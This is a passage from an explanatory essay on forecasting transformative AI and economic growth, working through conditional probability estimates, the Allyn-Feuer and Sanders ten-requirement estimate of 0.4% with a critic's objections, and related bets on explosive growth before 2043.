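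The chance of a fourfold rise in world output by 2046 also depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives, which a single cut-off date obscures. Suppose AI of this kind has a 15% chance of arriving by 2031, a 15% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2036, and a 20% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2041. If the chance of a fourfold rise is 30%, 10% and 2% for those three periods, and 0.5% if it arrives later or never, the total is 6.7%. If every arrival date is five years later, the total falls to about 2%.

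The same method works for a halving of world output, but AI could arrive late in the period and still cause one, because a catastrophe can destroy output within months. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, and the chance of a halving is 2% if it arrives and 0.5% if it doesn't, the overall chance of a halving is 1.25%. The 0.5% has to include the risk of a war over AI, which could start before transformative AI exists.

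### Reasoning backwards from growth to AI

The formula also limits what a forecaster can consistently believe about AI. Since the second term can't be negative,

P(early AI) ≤ P(fourfold) / P(fourfold given early AI)

If someone thinks a fourfold rise has no more than a 5% chance of happening, and that early AI would have a 50% chance of causing one, they can't consistently put the chance of early AI above 10% (0.05/0.50).

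The arithmetic is always correct, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the 5% ceiling. If that ceiling comes from counting past twenty-year periods, it isn't based on evidence about AI. A forecaster could use the same reasoning to claim to prove that early AI was unlikely without examining a single AI system.

For the inference to be sound, the ceiling must be based on evidence that would have been different if transformative AI were coming, and the 50% must be well founded and refer to the same twenty years. The argument from interest rates uses evidence of this kind, but those rates can't rule out a 10% chance of a fourfold rise, so the ceiling they provide is too high to tell us much.

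Now suppose direct evidence about AI persuades the forecaster that early AI has a 40% chance. The three beliefs are now inconsistent, so one has to change. If the forecaster still believes early AI would have a 50% chance of causing a fourfold rise, the overall chance of a fourfold rise must be at least 20%. If the forecaster keeps the 5% ceiling, early AI can have at most a 12.5% chance of causing one. The forecaster should change whichever number has the least support. A ceiling taken from the historical record alone should usually be revised first, but the 50% is also open to doubt because nobody has observed an economy with transformative AI.

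Kokotajlo reasoned in the other direction, from fast growth to early AI, in *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* He used a definition from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, under which world output more than doubles within four years of transformative AI's arrival. On the median path of Roodman's model, output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, so transformative AI would arrive around 2037. He warned against relying on that date, because the model leaves out more relevant evidence about AI and its past predictions have been overconfident. He still thought it useful for answering people who say such growth would have no historical precedent.

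### Ten steps to 0.4%

The chance of early AI can be split further, but an entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest shows the risks of doing so. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten requirements and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met. The contest's judges had put the overall chance between about 10% and 45%.

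| Requirement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause one | 90% |
| War doesn't cause one | 70% |
| Pandemics don't cause one | 90% |
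| Economic depressions don't cause one | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The estimates look moderate individually, with a geometric mean of 58%. That mean would have to be 79% for their product to reach even 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said the method can go wrong by overlooking alternative routes or by failing to adjust later estimates for earlier successes, and believed they had avoided both errors.

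A critic in the forum discussion of the paper objected that progress on many of the requirements can make up for shortfalls in others. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots. Suppose, for example, that AI needs a hundredfold improvement in efficiency, and that software and hardware are each independently equally likely to improve 1-fold (no gain), 10-fold or 100-fold. Requiring both to improve at least 10-fold gives a 44% chance of success. Requiring only that their combined improvement reach 100-fold gives 67%, because a 100-fold gain in one can make up for no gain in the other.

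The critic also objected that war and regulation are reasons to expect a later date rather than separate hurdles, and that a fair list would include reasons to expect an earlier one. Sanders replied that the estimates already allowed for faster progress in chips and power once AI was advancing, and that they covered only disasters severe enough to delay AI beyond 2043. The two agreed that they differed most on how much AI would speed up its own development.

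Later progress bears most directly on the first three requirements. AI has succeeded with olympiad and research problems since 2023, so a lack of suitable algorithms is a less likely obstacle. The 16% for running costs depended on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. That is at least 100,000 times the common estimate, which Erdil and Besiroglu use. The critic had already pointed out that AI matched people at some visual tasks with far less computing than such a figure implied. The price of using AI models has also fallen roughly a thousandfold.

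If, as an illustration, we raise the first three estimates to 95%, 70% and 80% and leave the other seven unchanged, the combined probability rises from 0.4% to 5.5%. Progress on screen-based work is weaker evidence about robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that 27 of 31 past forecasts about self-driving cars had been too optimistic, and blamed rare situations and the cost of learning in the real world. Both problems also affect robots in homes and on building sites.

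Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate is right, the chance of a fourfold rise in world output could be higher. Their estimate required AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, and output could quadruple before that. In the discussion, Sanders said they would have given a higher probability to AI more than doubling world output.

According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Sanders nevertheless bet Matthew Barnett that neither world output nor world energy use would rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any single year before 2043. He staked $4,000 of index-fund shares against Barnett's $1,000. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet on output alone, citing political obstacles such as building permits that take a decade to obtain. Caplan's bet uses shares because $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett were right.
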